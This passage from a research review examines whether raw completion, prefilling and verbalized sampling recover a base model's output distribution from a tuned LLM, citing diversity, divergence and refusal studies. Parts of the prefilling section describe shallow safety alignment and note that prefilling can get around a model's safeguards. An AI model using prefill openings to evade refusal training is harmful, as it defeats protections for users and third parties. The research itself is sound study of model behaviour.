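| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.2 | 39.4 | 23.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 18.0 | 30.9 | 16.5 |
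| HumanEval (writing code) | 25.6 | 16.5 | 30.5 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 9.2 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| WSC273 (resolving pronouns) | 81.7 | 74.0 | 79.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge across subjects) | 54.1 | 48.7 | 48.8 |

Yun and colleagues present the results as a trade-off between formats, but the table is also relevant to recovery. On the first five benchmarks, removing the template moved the tuned model's score most of the way back to the base model's or somewhat past it. Three of the five scores went up, so the change isn't just a general loss of ability. On MMLU, the tuned model scored about five points below the base model in both formats, so that loss doesn't depend on the template.

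This is the best evidence in the study that the template switches on much of what tuning changed. But it is weak evidence about probabilities, because two models can have the same accuracy while assigning quite different probabilities to the answers. It also comes from one small model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning.

### The same story prompt for base and tuned models

A fairer test gives the base and tuned models identical text. Peeperkorn and colleagues did this with 53 premises from a Reddit forum where people post story ideas for others to write. They tested the base and tuned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo and OLMo 2. For each premise, they sampled 50 stories of up to 500 tokens in each of three setups: the base model with a completion prompt, the tuned model with the same prompt, and the tuned model with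 the chat template and the instruction "Write a story".

Each of the 50 samples began with the first 20 tokens of a different human story. Without these openings, the base models often produced repetitive text or text that wasn't a story.

Peeperkorn and colleagues measured output diversity in three ways, one based on shared word sequences and two on embeddings. In every lineage and on every measure, the base model's outputs were more diverse than the tuned model's with either prompt (p < 0.001). The tuned model's outputs were more diverse with the completion prompt than with the chat template (p < 0.01), except on the word-sequence measure for Llama 3.1.

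The completion prompt therefore closes only part of the gap. Peeperkorn and colleagues show the scores in bar charts without printing the values, so the exact share it closes is unknown. The p-values show that the differences were consistent across premises, not how large they were.

Because the text was identical, the template can't explain the remaining gap between the base model and the tuned model with the completion prompt. Post-training had changed the model's predictions even for an ordinary story without chat markers. However, the experiment gives little evidence about how closely the probabilities match, because each sample has a different human opening. There is therefore only one story per exact context, and the openings add the same human variety to all three conditions.

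The size of the remaining gap may depend on the post-training recipe. In the two OLMo lineages, Peeperkorn and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning reduced diversity, DPO reduced it much more, and the final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, had little effect. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows three lineages of the newer OLMo 3 and finds that the stage at which diversity falls varies with the training data. The "Think" models, which learn from a narrow set of worked reasoning, lost more diversity at supervised fine-tuning, while the "Instruct" models lost more at DPO.

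### Generation from almost nothing

The story experiment still specifies the kind of text the model should write. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) removed most of that constraint too. They gave 16 tuned models from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families 36 short openings with no chat template. The openings included "Actually,", "Let's break this down.", "This article presents" and a single punctuation mark. Each model generated 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens, for a total of 256,000 texts.

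Before this, they tested the template's effect by taking 50 samples from each of 14 models for the request "Write a metaphor about time." With the template, the metaphors were mostly rivers and weavers. Without it, they also included mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows. Putting one of the neutral openings inside a template didn't produce free text. Models often replied to "Let's think step by step." with a short question about what the user wanted to think through.

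Without the template, the 256,000 texts covered a wide range of subjects. GPT-OSS-120B labelled each text by topic, and 123 topics had at least 50 texts. But each model family strongly favored certain topics. Programming made up 27.1% of GPT-OSS outputs and mathematics 24.6%, a combined 51.7%, compared with 22.7% for Qwen and 19.9% for DeepSeek. Llama models wrote the smallest share of technical text and the largest share of literature (9.1%), DeepSeek models wrote religious text more often than the others (4.6%), and Qwen models produced a distinctive cluster of multiple-choice exam questions.

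Kwon and Zou used a GPT-OSS model to label GPT-OSS outputs, which risks biased labels. They repeated the labelling on a subset with a Claude and a Gemini model, and both also put more than half of the GPT-OSS texts in mathematics or programming.

It is unlikely that over half of the web pages that might follow such openings are about mathematics or programming. Some of the openings do suggest mathematics, such as "Let's think step by step", a common phrase in prompts for mathematics problems. But the two subjects also ranked near the top after conversational openings like "Actually," and after bare punctuation. One GPT-OSS sample that Kwon and Zou print includes a guess that a problem comes from a computing olympiad, discussion of a different algorithm and a plan for the code. It reads like the working of a model trained to reason through problems, as GPT-OSS models are. Kwon and Zou suggest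 that Qwen's exam questions reflect heavy use of multiple-choice exam data in training.

So each model family may be reproducing its later training data, not the web text it learned first. In that case, removing the chat template would make outputs more varied than the assistant's, but post-training would still have shaped their distribution, which the base model never had.

However, Kwon and Zou compared the topic mixes of different models on a scale where 1 means identical, and the instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3-235B scored 0.93. That is about as close as Qwen's topic mixes on two random halves of the openings (0.94). If the two models share a base model but differ in their post-training, most of the topic mix must come from something they have in common. That could be pretraining, where developers can also include a lot of mathematics, code and exam papers, or post-training data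 used for both.

Some of the outputs also look like web text. A few of the Llama texts repeated links to social media accounts. Most of these links didn't work, but one text contained links to a Facebook and an Instagram account that were accessible in January 2026.

Kwon and Zou tested only tuned models, so the obvious control is to give the same openings to the base checkpoints. These exist for at least some of the models, including Llama 3.1 405B, whose base version Milička and colleagues used. OpenAI released GPT-OSS, the most striking case, without a base version. The OLMo 3 lineages would allow an even better experiment, since their developers released a checkpoint for every stage of post-training. If a preference for mathematics appeared only after a particular stage, that would show which stage introduced it in that lineage.

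The missing control also makes the repetitive text hard to interpret. Kwon and Zou counted a text as repetitive if a phrase of at least 10 characters occurred five or more times in a row and the repetition made up at least 5% of the text. This happened in 6.8% of all outputs, including 1.9% of DeepSeek's and 10.3% of Qwen's, and the loop nearly always ran until the token limit. Before analysing topics, they cut each text off where the repetition began. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that base models can also fall into loops when writing stories, so a tuned model that loops in 10% of its texts could be close to its base model or far from it.

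The repeated phrases are more informative than the rate of repetition. Polite phrases such as "feel free to" and "let me know" appeared in 27.8% of Qwen's repetitive texts and 26.9% of GPT-OSS's, but only 0.6% of DeepSeek's. People also write such phrases in emails, but the frequency of these phrases suggests that the assistant's habits often persist without chat markers.

### Which interfaces accept raw text

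Most commercial models can't be used this way. The standard chat interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take a list of messages and add the template on the company's servers, so pasted plain text still arrives as a user's turn. In 2025, Milička and colleagues could still use two older OpenAI models for plain continuation, the base model davinci-002 and GPT-3.5-turbo in a completion mode. GPT-3.5-turbo continued Czech texts without a system prompt even though OpenAI had trained it with RLHF. OpenAI has withdrawn older completion models before, so this access may not last, and neither model's output shows how a current flagship would continue a text.

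In practice, raw completion with current tuned models requires open weights, run on one's own hardware or through a hosting company that passes text to the model unchanged. Kwon and Zou studied only open models, partly because a company that serves a closed model may add a hidden system prompt or edit the output.

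## Prefilling the start of the answer

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. Unlike raw completion, it can leave the chat template in place. The supplied words go after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model processes them as if it had generated them. Prefilling might help recover the base model's distribution because post-training may change mainly the opening of an answer. If the tuned model's later predictions are still close to the base model's, supplying the opening skips the part that changed.

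### What a prefix could recover

The probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the probability of its first $k$ tokens times the probability of everything after them:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi(y_{\le k}\mid x)\;\pi(y_{>k}\mid x,\,y_{\le k})$$

Prefilling supplies the opening and samples from the last term. Even if that term were identical in the two models, the probability of the opening would still be missing. Suppose a base model begins its answer with "Yes" 70% of the time. Prefilling "Yes" might recover the base model's distribution of reasons for saying yes, but the outputs wouldn't reveal the 70%. Recovering the whole distribution would require drawing the openings from the base model, and someone with that access would have little need for the tuned model.

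A neutral lead-in such as "My answer is" delays the choice between yes and no by a few tokens. This helps only if post-training changed the model's predictions at early positions specifically, rather than the choice between yes and no wherever it occurs. The closed-form optimum for training with a KL penalty gives reason to doubt that prefilling helps, because the reward still reweights every continuation of the prefix. Under that formula, prefilling recovers the base model's predictions exactly only if all continuations receive the same reward.

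### Ranking the tuned model's tokens in its base

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, introduced a comparison that later work still uses. They gave a tuned model 1,000 queries and took its most likely token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. At each position they gave the base model the same query and the answer so far, and looked up how highly it ranked the token that the tuned model had chosen. These are the averages they report for Llama 2 7B and its chat version, with the last two shares worked out by subtraction:

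| Position | Rank of the tuned model's token in the base model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 1st | 77.7% |
| Marginal | 2nd or 3rd | 14.5% |
| Shifted | 4th or lower | 7.8% |

Across three pairs of models, Lin and colleagues found that 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted. These were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank", "Remember" and words of apology. Factual words were mostly unshifted. In an example about a dog breed, the base model also ranked the answer, "Chihuahua", first.

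The KL divergence between the models fell as the answer went on, and the base model's probability for the tuned model's token rose to close to 1 near the end. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's token had an average rank better than 5 in the base model.

### Divergence by position

KL divergence compares the whole next-token distribution, not only the top token. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured it from tuned to base model at each position for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They used 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer from another model. For both model pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

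This is better evidence for prefilling than the rank comparison, because the tuned models would almost never have written these answers on their own. Qi and colleagues argue that training does little to change what a model writes after such an opening. People who write demonstration answers don't normally begin with harmful text and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model generates, so a model that always opens with a refusal gets almost no feedback on other answers. If that is right, prefilling should work best with openings that the tuned model would hardly ever generate.

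The result may not extend far beyond refusals, where the first few words determine most of what follows. Some newer safety training also changes answers beyond those first words. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models to reason about safety, and their divergence from the base model stayed high throughout answers to safety prompts but very low on general ones. The models in *ShallowDefend* (2026) assess the user's intent before they commit to an answer. They diverged sharply from the base model at the first position and remained different from it throughout.

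### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write much longer answers than Llama 2 did. Because the lengths also vary widely, *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) calls comparisons by absolute position misleading and measures position as a fraction of the answer instead.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO and SimpleRL, two reasoning models that other groups trained from it with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The team measured the differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that ranges from 0 to ln 2 (about 0.69). On the reasoning models' own answers to competition mathematics problems, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. On average it was highest at the start, fell through the middle and rose a little at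 the end, but individual answers had large differences scattered throughout.

Token differences beyond the opening of the answer also affect accuracy. The team let the base model write the answers but substituted the reasoning model's token wherever the two diverged strongly. For SimpleRL, about 38 substitutions per answer raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, roughly the reasoning model's own level. For DAPO, about 280 substitutions raised it from 8% to over 44%. The first few substitutions helped, but accuracy kept rising gradually as the team allowed more.

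Supervised fine-tuning spreads its changes more widely. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics questions by reinforcement learning and, separately, by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, then compared each result with the base model. The figures below are for the supervised version trained on solutions from the stronger model's non-thinking mode.

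| Difference from the base model | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in token rank | 0.98 | 10.6 |
| KL divergence, mathematics problems | 0.084 | 0.372 |
| KL divergence, following instructions | 0.019 | 0.283 |

The supervised model's shifts occurred at many positions throughout the answer. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' three categories to its own models and also found far fewer shifted tokens after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

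Many released assistants go through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so the close agreement between base models and models trained only by reinforcement learning is a poor guide to them. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, OLMo 3 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its semantic diversity, averaged over 15 tasks, while the full "Think" and "Instruct" pipelines kept 38% and 34%.

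### Why agreement on tokens is not recovery

Two models can agree on the top token and still have very different distributions. Lin and colleagues' method would count a position as unshifted even if the top token had a probability of 0.70 in the base model and 0.95 in the tuned one. These differences compound over successive tokens. If the top token has a probability of 0.99 in the tuned model and 0.6 in the base model at 20 positions in a row, the tuned model produces that exact run 82% of the time and the base model about once in 27,000 attempts.

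This happens in practice. In *Sparse but Critical*, the reasoning models had the same top token as the base model at about 30% of the positions where they diverged strongly. A low KL divergence from tuned to base isn't conclusive either, because this direction barely penalises the tuned model for losing alternatives that the base model had.

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the finding that base and tuned models mostly agree on the next token, but its pilot test showed a large gap in the variety of their answers. Out of ten answers to the same prompt, the base version of Llama 3 8B gave 8.13 distinct ones on average and the tuned version gave 2.58. Some of the base model's variety came from bad answers, since a reward model scored its outputs at 1.28 on average, compared with 7.62 for the tuned model's.

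The comparison is also limited because greedy decoding produces only one answer from the tuned model and misses the answers that the base model would have given instead. In addition, the base model conditions on the tuned model's answer so far, and a long stretch of assistant prose makes more assistant prose easy to predict. Part of the fall in divergence may therefore come from the accumulating context rather than from the effects of post-training fading.

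Human-written text avoids this problem. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2, OLMo and their RLHF versions on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and chat data. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next tokens higher probabilities. The RLHF versions had consistently higher perplexity than their base models, and further training on the same kinds of text didn't close the gap.

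However, the tuned models were narrow mainly on their own text, where the most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. On human text, the tuned models spread their probability about as widely as the base models or slightly more widely. So a human-written prefix could restore much of a tuned model's variety, but the model's probabilities would still be wrong.

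Li and colleagues also found that the narrowing returns late in an answer, where a short prefix would have little influence. They drew 100 continuations of each of 80 prompts and lined up the shared passages. The tuned models' outputs overlapped most near the beginning and the end.

The prefix also steers the model toward a particular kind of text. When Qi and colleagues made the base version of Llama 2 7B begin its answers to harmful requests with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training. Assistant-style text in the prompt can also make a base model's answers less varied. When Lake and colleagues put three example answers in the Llama 2 base model's prompt, the similarity among its own answers to open-ended questions rose from 0.11 to 0.24, compared with 0.34 for the chat model. If someone prefills "Sure, here are some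 ideas", even a perfect match to the base model would recover only its predictions for documents that contain those words, and those documents are probably mostly assistant answers.

### Tests with the same opening

The story experiment by Peeperkorn and colleagues in effect tested prefilling, since every story had a human opening, and the tuned models' stories were still less diverse than their base models'. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) had several model families write stories that begin "Once upon a time". It prefilled those words for the base models and asked the tuned models to start with them. The tuned models' stories were substantially less diverse in meaning under every prompting method tested. But the tuned models also read an instruction, so the contexts weren't identical.

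Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, controlled the prefix more tightly. They measured the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. In ordinary generation it was two to five times higher for base models than for tuned ones, and at the start of the output the difference could be as large as 12 versus 1.2. When they replaced the opening with a block of random tokens, the branching factor jumped in both base and tuned models, then fell as the models generated more text. Post-training affected how high it was and how quickly it fell.

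This suggests that an unexpected prefix makes a tuned model's output more varied for a while but doesn't remove the effect of post-training. Random tokens are an extreme choice of prefix, though, and the branching factor measures only spread, not whether the right tokens gained probability.

Prefilling also failed to restore variety in the OLMo 3 "Think" reasoning models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* prefilled an empty reasoning block so that the models answered directly. The diversity of their answers stayed about the same on nearly every task and rose slightly for stories, while accuracy on math and coding problems dropped by 18 to 32 points. An empty reasoning block is still part of the assistant's format, so this result is only weak evidence about prefills that look like ordinary web text.

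No published study seems to have prefilled a tuned model inside its chat template and compared its next-token probabilities with the base model's after the same natural opening. The OLMo 3 checkpoints could be used for this comparison. Testing openings of different lengths, sampled from the base model, would show how many tokens it takes for the divergence to become small, if it ever does.

### Which interfaces allow it

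Prefilling requires an interface that accepts an unfinished assistant turn. As with raw completion, open weights on one's own hardware always allow it. Among closed models, Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic offered prefilling for Claude as a way to steer the model better. That may no longer hold, since a provider can withdraw the feature with any new model. Providers also have a motive to do so, because people can use prefilling to get around a model's safeguards. For a current closed model, the only safe guide is the provider's documentation for that specific model.

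## Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling works in an ordinary chat window, whereas raw completion and prefilling need an interface that accepts unusual input. The user asks for several answers in one call, each with a probability, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the method alongside their account of typicality bias, claim that it recovers the diversity of the base model. It does make outputs much more varied, but there is less evidence that it recovers the base model's diversity. Their experiments mostly measure how spread out the answers are, or how well they match word counts from a web corpus, rather than how well they match a base model's probabilities.

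### The procedure

The method has four steps:

1. Ask for $k$ answers in a fixed format such as JSON, each with its estimated probability "relative to the full distribution".
2. Parse the reply into pairs of an answer $y_i$ and a stated probability $\hat p_i$.
3. Divide the stated probabilities by their sum and draw an answer with the resulting weights.
4. Repeat the call until there are enough answers.

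In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the model gives five jokes about coffee with probabilities 0.12, 0.07, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.06. These add up to 0.47, which leaves 0.53 for all the jokes it didn't list. If we rescale the five probabilities to add up to 1, a random draw would pick the third joke 32% of the time.

Most of their experiments skip the third step and use every answer the model lists. For creative writing, they collected 30 responses per prompt by asking for five at a time. Longer lists gave more variety but lower quality.

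There are three main variants. In the first, the model writes out its reasoning before listing answers. In the second, the user asks for more answers in later turns of the same conversation. In the third, the user asks only for answers whose probability is below some threshold, such as 0.10.

### Why different prompts might reach different modes

Zhang and colleagues explain the method with a simplified picture of mode collapse. Suppose post-training has narrowed a model so much that it always answers a given prompt with the reply that was most likely under the base model. The user can still get variety by asking for several answers in one reply.

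If the prompt asks for one joke, the reply is the base model's most likely joke. If it asks for a list, the reply is one fixed list, and choosing from it at random makes every joke on it equally likely. If it asks for jokes with probabilities, the reply is one fixed distribution that the user can sample from. Those probabilities could in principle be the base model's own.

The table applies this to an invented question. The first row shows the base model's probabilities for five named answers. The base model spreads the remaining 0.05 over rarer answers.

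| Source of answers | A | B | C | D | E | Others | TV from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Request for one answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Request for a list of five | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Request for five with probabilities, all accurate | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Accurate sampling of answers below 0.10 only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.82 |

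The proof that a request with probabilities can reproduce the base distribution assumes that the model collapses completely on the new prompt too, which Zhang and colleagues call a coarse assumption. If it were literally true, repeating the call would only return the same five answers. The proof also lets the list contain every possible answer, whereas real lists have five or twenty. In the table, the missing answers account for the remaining TV distance of 0.05, but for poems, almost all of the probability belongs to poems that no list contains.

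The crucial assumption is that the stated probabilities match the base model's. The proof constructs a reply containing the base model's probabilities and shows that sampling from that reply gives the base distribution. If each stated probability is off by at most some amount, so is each resulting probability. The proof does not show that a tuned model would write such a reply.

According to the theory, the model should respond to a request for jokes with probabilities by writing the base model's most likely continuation. Web pages that list jokes with probabilities must be rare, and the people who wrote them wouldn't have known how likely a language model was to produce each joke. So the theory explains why the prompt gives more variety than a request for one answer, but whether the probabilities are accurate has to be tested.

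### Gains in variety

For poems, stories and jokes, Zhang and colleagues turned each response into an embedding and computed the average similarity between pairs. Their diversity score is 100 times one minus that average, so a score of 0 means that all the responses are equivalent. These are the averages across the models they tested:

| Prompting method | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
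| One answer per call | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| One answer per call, after reasoning | 12.2 | 23.2 | 39.9 |
| One more answer in each turn of a conversation | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| A list in one call | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Verbalized sampling | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Verbalized sampling over several turns | 23.2 | 36.0 | 62.8 |
| Verbalized sampling after reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Much of verbalized sampling's gain comes from asking for several answers at once. Asking for a list without probabilities achieved 59% of the gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes.

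Human raters saw a larger difference between the two methods on stories. Thirty people per task rated pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). For stories, the list scored 2.76, about the same as single answers (2.74), while verbalized sampling scored 3.06. For jokes, the list (2.93) was close to verbalized sampling (3.01), and both scored much higher than single answers (1.83). Asking for probabilities therefore seems to make outputs more varied than asking for a list alone does, at least for longer texts.

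The larger models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as their smaller versions. Basic verbalized sampling lowered quality somewhat, as judged by another language model, but less for the larger models. The larger models' answers improved in quality when the models reasoned first or answered over several turns.

The variety is also useful for generating training data. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions and fine-tuned smaller models on them. The smaller models' average accuracy on three benchmarks was 32.8% before fine-tuning. Afterwards it was 30.6% with questions requested one at a time, 34.3% with lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling.

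### Keeping two thirds of the base model's diversity

In one experiment that includes a base model, Zhang and colleagues gave the poem task to Tülu 3, a family of open models with a released checkpoint after each stage of post-training. The models are built on the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1, which had a diversity score of 45.4. With single answers, the score fell to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8 after preference optimisation (DPO). With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30 throughout. After DPO, verbalized sampling kept 66.8% of the base model's score, compared with 23.8% for single answers.

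DPO's training data may explain the flat line. The data consists of pairs of single answers and probably contains few requests for answers with probabilities, so verbalized sampling may avoid some of the narrowing. Post-training may also rarely cover prompts without the chat template, which would help explain why leaving it out increases variety.

However, two sets of poems with no subject in common can have the same diversity score, so recovering 66.8% of the base model's score doesn't mean recovering 66.8% of its distribution. Some of the base model's 45.4 may also come from incoherent text, so a user wouldn't necessarily want to match it.

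The stories that Zhang and colleagues print suggest that verbalized sampling can produce content quite different from a base model's. When asked directly for a story about a bear, the model wrote three times about an old bear ambling through a forest. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a bear who works as a tax accountant in Seattle, a constellation that comes down to Earth as a bear, and a bear who wakes to find the forest turned into glass. These stories are more original, but most human stories about bears are probably more ordinary, so the outputs look more like an assistant's attempt at unusual stories than a sample of human ones.

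The safety results also hint that verbalized sampling doesn't fully recover the base model's distribution. Zhang and colleagues gave six models 353 harmful requests, and the models refused 98.2% of the time when asked directly and 97.5% with verbalized sampling. Qi and colleagues' results for Llama 2 suggest that a base model would refuse much less often. The high refusal rate is good for anyone deploying the method, but developers train hardest on harmful requests, so behaviour may change more on other requests.

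### Naming a US state

A question with 50 possible answers allows a more direct test, because one can compare the probability of each answer. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 to name a US state, and sampled 500 single answers. In two other prompts, they asked for a list of all possible answers, with and without probabilities, and averaged each prompt's results over ten trials. For comparison, they counted how often each state's name occurs in RedPajama, an open corpus of about 900 million web documents.

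| KL divergence from corpus frequencies | Single answers | List | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.16 | 0.438 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.89 | 0.438 | 0.132 |

Claude named California in about 95% of single answers and Texas in most of the rest. The very large divergences for single answers add little information beyond this. The divergence from the corpus to a model that never names most of the states should be infinite, so a finite value must depend on the small number used to replace the zero probabilities.

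The list is a better comparison because it names every state once, which amounts to a uniform distribution. Verbalized sampling's divergence from the corpus frequencies was 70% to 72% lower than the list's, so the stated probabilities contain information about which states people write about most.

But corpus frequencies are a different target from the base model's answer probabilities. A base model that reads "Name a US state" predicts what would follow those words, perhaps a quiz answer or another instruction, and needn't name states in proportion to how often they occur on the web. The counts are also rough. Washington ranks third in the reference, presumably because many mentions refer to the capital or the president. And a model could produce similar numbers from general knowledge of which states are large or famous, without access to its predictions from before post-training.

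Zhang and colleagues could have run a stricter test with the models they already used. The Llama 3.1 base model's weights are public, so they could have computed its exact probability for each state name and compared it with the probability given in Tülu 3's answers. They describe the US-state experiment as a proof of concept and leave more complex domains to future work.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) describes checks of this kind on countries and programming languages as well as states. They measure the correlation between each answer's stated probability and its corpus frequency, which is a weaker test than whether the two match. If every stated probability were halfway between the corpus frequency and a uniform distribution, the correlation would still be 1, even though a state with a corpus frequency of 12% would get 7%.

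### Lists can't repeat themselves

In a broader test, Zhang and colleagues used 40 questions, such as naming a chemical element or a country in Europe, that each had at least 20 valid answers. They asked for 20 answers per call and collected 100 answers to each question.

| Average over models | Single answers | List | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from corpus frequencies | 14.43 | 4.27 | 3.50 |
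| Share of valid answers found | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Share of answers that were correct | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Asking for probabilities has a small advantage over asking for a plain list, and the divergences have a standard deviation of 3 to 4. For this test, Zhang and colleagues also ignored the stated probabilities and counted how often each answer appeared. Counting limits how well any list-based method can do. The hundred answers came from five calls, so an answer can appear at most five times if no list repeats it. An answer with a 12% share of the corpus mentions would then get at most 5%.

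The same limit explains some of the results for rolling a fair die. The experiment collected 600 rolls, five per call, over 120 calls. With single answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro rolled a 4 in 297 of the 600 cases. With lists, it produced four of the faces 120 times each, another 117 times and the last 3 times. It evidently gave five different faces in every call and almost always left out the same one. With verbalized sampling, the counts ranged from 70 to 120, which is much closer to uniform, with a KL divergence of 0.014 compared with 0.159 for lists.

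No face appeared more than 120 times with verbalized sampling either, which suggests that no list repeated a face. Five rolls of a real die give five different faces only about 9% of the time, so the rolls within a call depend heavily on one another, even though the overall frequencies look fair.

This happens because a model generates a list from left to right. It samples the second answer given the first answer and the request for several answers, and a sensible continuation avoids repetition. This helps someone who wants five different jokes, but it is a serious flaw for someone who wants independent samples, such as a researcher simulating survey respondents. Drawing only one answer from each call, using the stated probabilities, avoids the dependence between answers, but the model must then generate a whole list for each sample.

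Zhang and colleagues simulated conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to a charity. At each turn, the model proposed several replies for the person being persuaded, and a random draw selected one, using either the stated probabilities or equal chances. Both versions made the language more varied and brought the simulated donations closer to those of the human participants than direct prompting did. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on the human conversations. This is evidence that the method helps match human behavior, not that it recovers the base model's distribution.

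### What the numbers mean for longer texts

A stated probability has a clear meaning for a state or a die roll, but it is hard to take literally for a joke or a poem. If a base model gives each token of a 20-token joke a probability of one half, the whole joke has a probability of about one in a million, and a poem has a far smaller one. So when a model puts 0.12 next to a particular joke, that number can't be the probability that the base model would produce that text. It might be the probability of that kind of joke, or a measure of how typical the joke seems.

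Zhang and colleagues tried seven definitions of the number the prompt requests with each answer, including probability, percentage, confidence, perplexity and negative log-likelihood. All of them increased diversity, and none was reliably best. A chat model has no obvious way to calculate its own perplexity, and a lower perplexity means a more likely answer, the reverse of probability. If such different definitions all work, the added diversity probably comes from asking the model to consider many possible answers, not from accurate numbers. Consistent with this more modest reading, Zhang and colleagues say in the abstract of the 2026 conference version that the prompt "relieves the pressure to produce a single 'typical' answer", although they still describe the result as unlocking pre-trained diversity.

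The probability limit raises a similar problem. Every poem has a probability far below 0.10, so a literal limit of 0.10 would exclude nothing. Yet the diversity of poems, stories and jokes generally rose as Zhang and colleagues lowered the limit from 1 to 0.001. The limit seems to act as a request for something unusual.

With a small set of answers, the limit excludes some of them, which moves the output away from the base distribution. In the invented example above, the answers below 0.10 make up only 18% of the base model's probability, so even sampling them in exactly the right proportions gives a TV distance of 0.82 from the base model, which is worse than always giving the most likely answer. On the 40 questions, lowering the limit to around 0.10 helped the models find more of the valid answers, but correctness gradually fell, and limits below 0.01 often produced empty replies. Here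 Zhang and colleagues used closeness to a uniform distribution as a measure of success, which is reasonable for finding rare answers, but a faithful copy of an uneven base distribution would score poorly on it.

### Evidence from other groups

Other work supports asking for many answers at once but is more mixed about the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models with a plain instruction to list as many valid answers as possible. Asking for all the answers in one call gave the most diverse set of the prompt templates compared, ahead of asking for one or two at a time. On 23 simple questions with known sets of answers, such as naming a country in North America, the best model found 96.9% of the answers with 50 attempts per question. A plain list can therefore be nearly enough to cover a small set of answers, but it doesn't show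 how probable each one is.

Jhang provides evidence that the stated probabilities can be informative. He asked models how likely a statement was before and after a new piece of evidence, which human annotators had marked as raising or lowering the probability. Models gave five estimates with a weight for each. In 14 of 15 model configurations, the weighted average moved further in the correct direction than the simple average did. In tests on two OpenAI models, leaving the weights out of the prompt also halved the spread of the five estimates. However, useful weights on a model's own estimates are still very different from a base model's probabilities over text. Jhang also cites work in which the stated confidences of several candidates often add up to more than 1. The user then has to rescale them and can't tell how much probability belongs to answers that aren't on the list.

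Small models may gain little from prompting of any kind. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to sample from distributions described in the prompt. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. They report limited success with prompting, and the best method that required no training removed only 19% of the error. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that less capable models benefit less from verbalized sampling. But the prompt specified the target distribution, so the experiment didn't test whether prompting can recover a base model's distribution.

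## Describing a distribution versus sampling from it

When the possible answers are few and known in advance, the user doesn't need example answers and can instead ask the model for the share of each outcome, which is called describing a distribution. Several groups have found that tuned models describe a distribution far more accurately than they sample from it one outcome per call. It is less clear whether an accurate description is evidence about the base model's probabilities, because the experiments compare descriptions either with a distribution stated in the prompt or with data on human behaviour.

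### One outcome per call

Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o which distribution to follow and asked for a single outcome per call, with 200 separate calls for each target distribution at temperature 1.

| Requested distribution | Outcomes of 200 calls |
|---|---|
| Always 5 | Always 5 |
| A 70%, B 30% | Always A |
| Three options at 50%, 30% and 20% | First option in 98% of calls |
| 1 or 5 with equal chances, never 2, 3 or 4 | Always 1 |
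| Five options at 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% | Always the first option |
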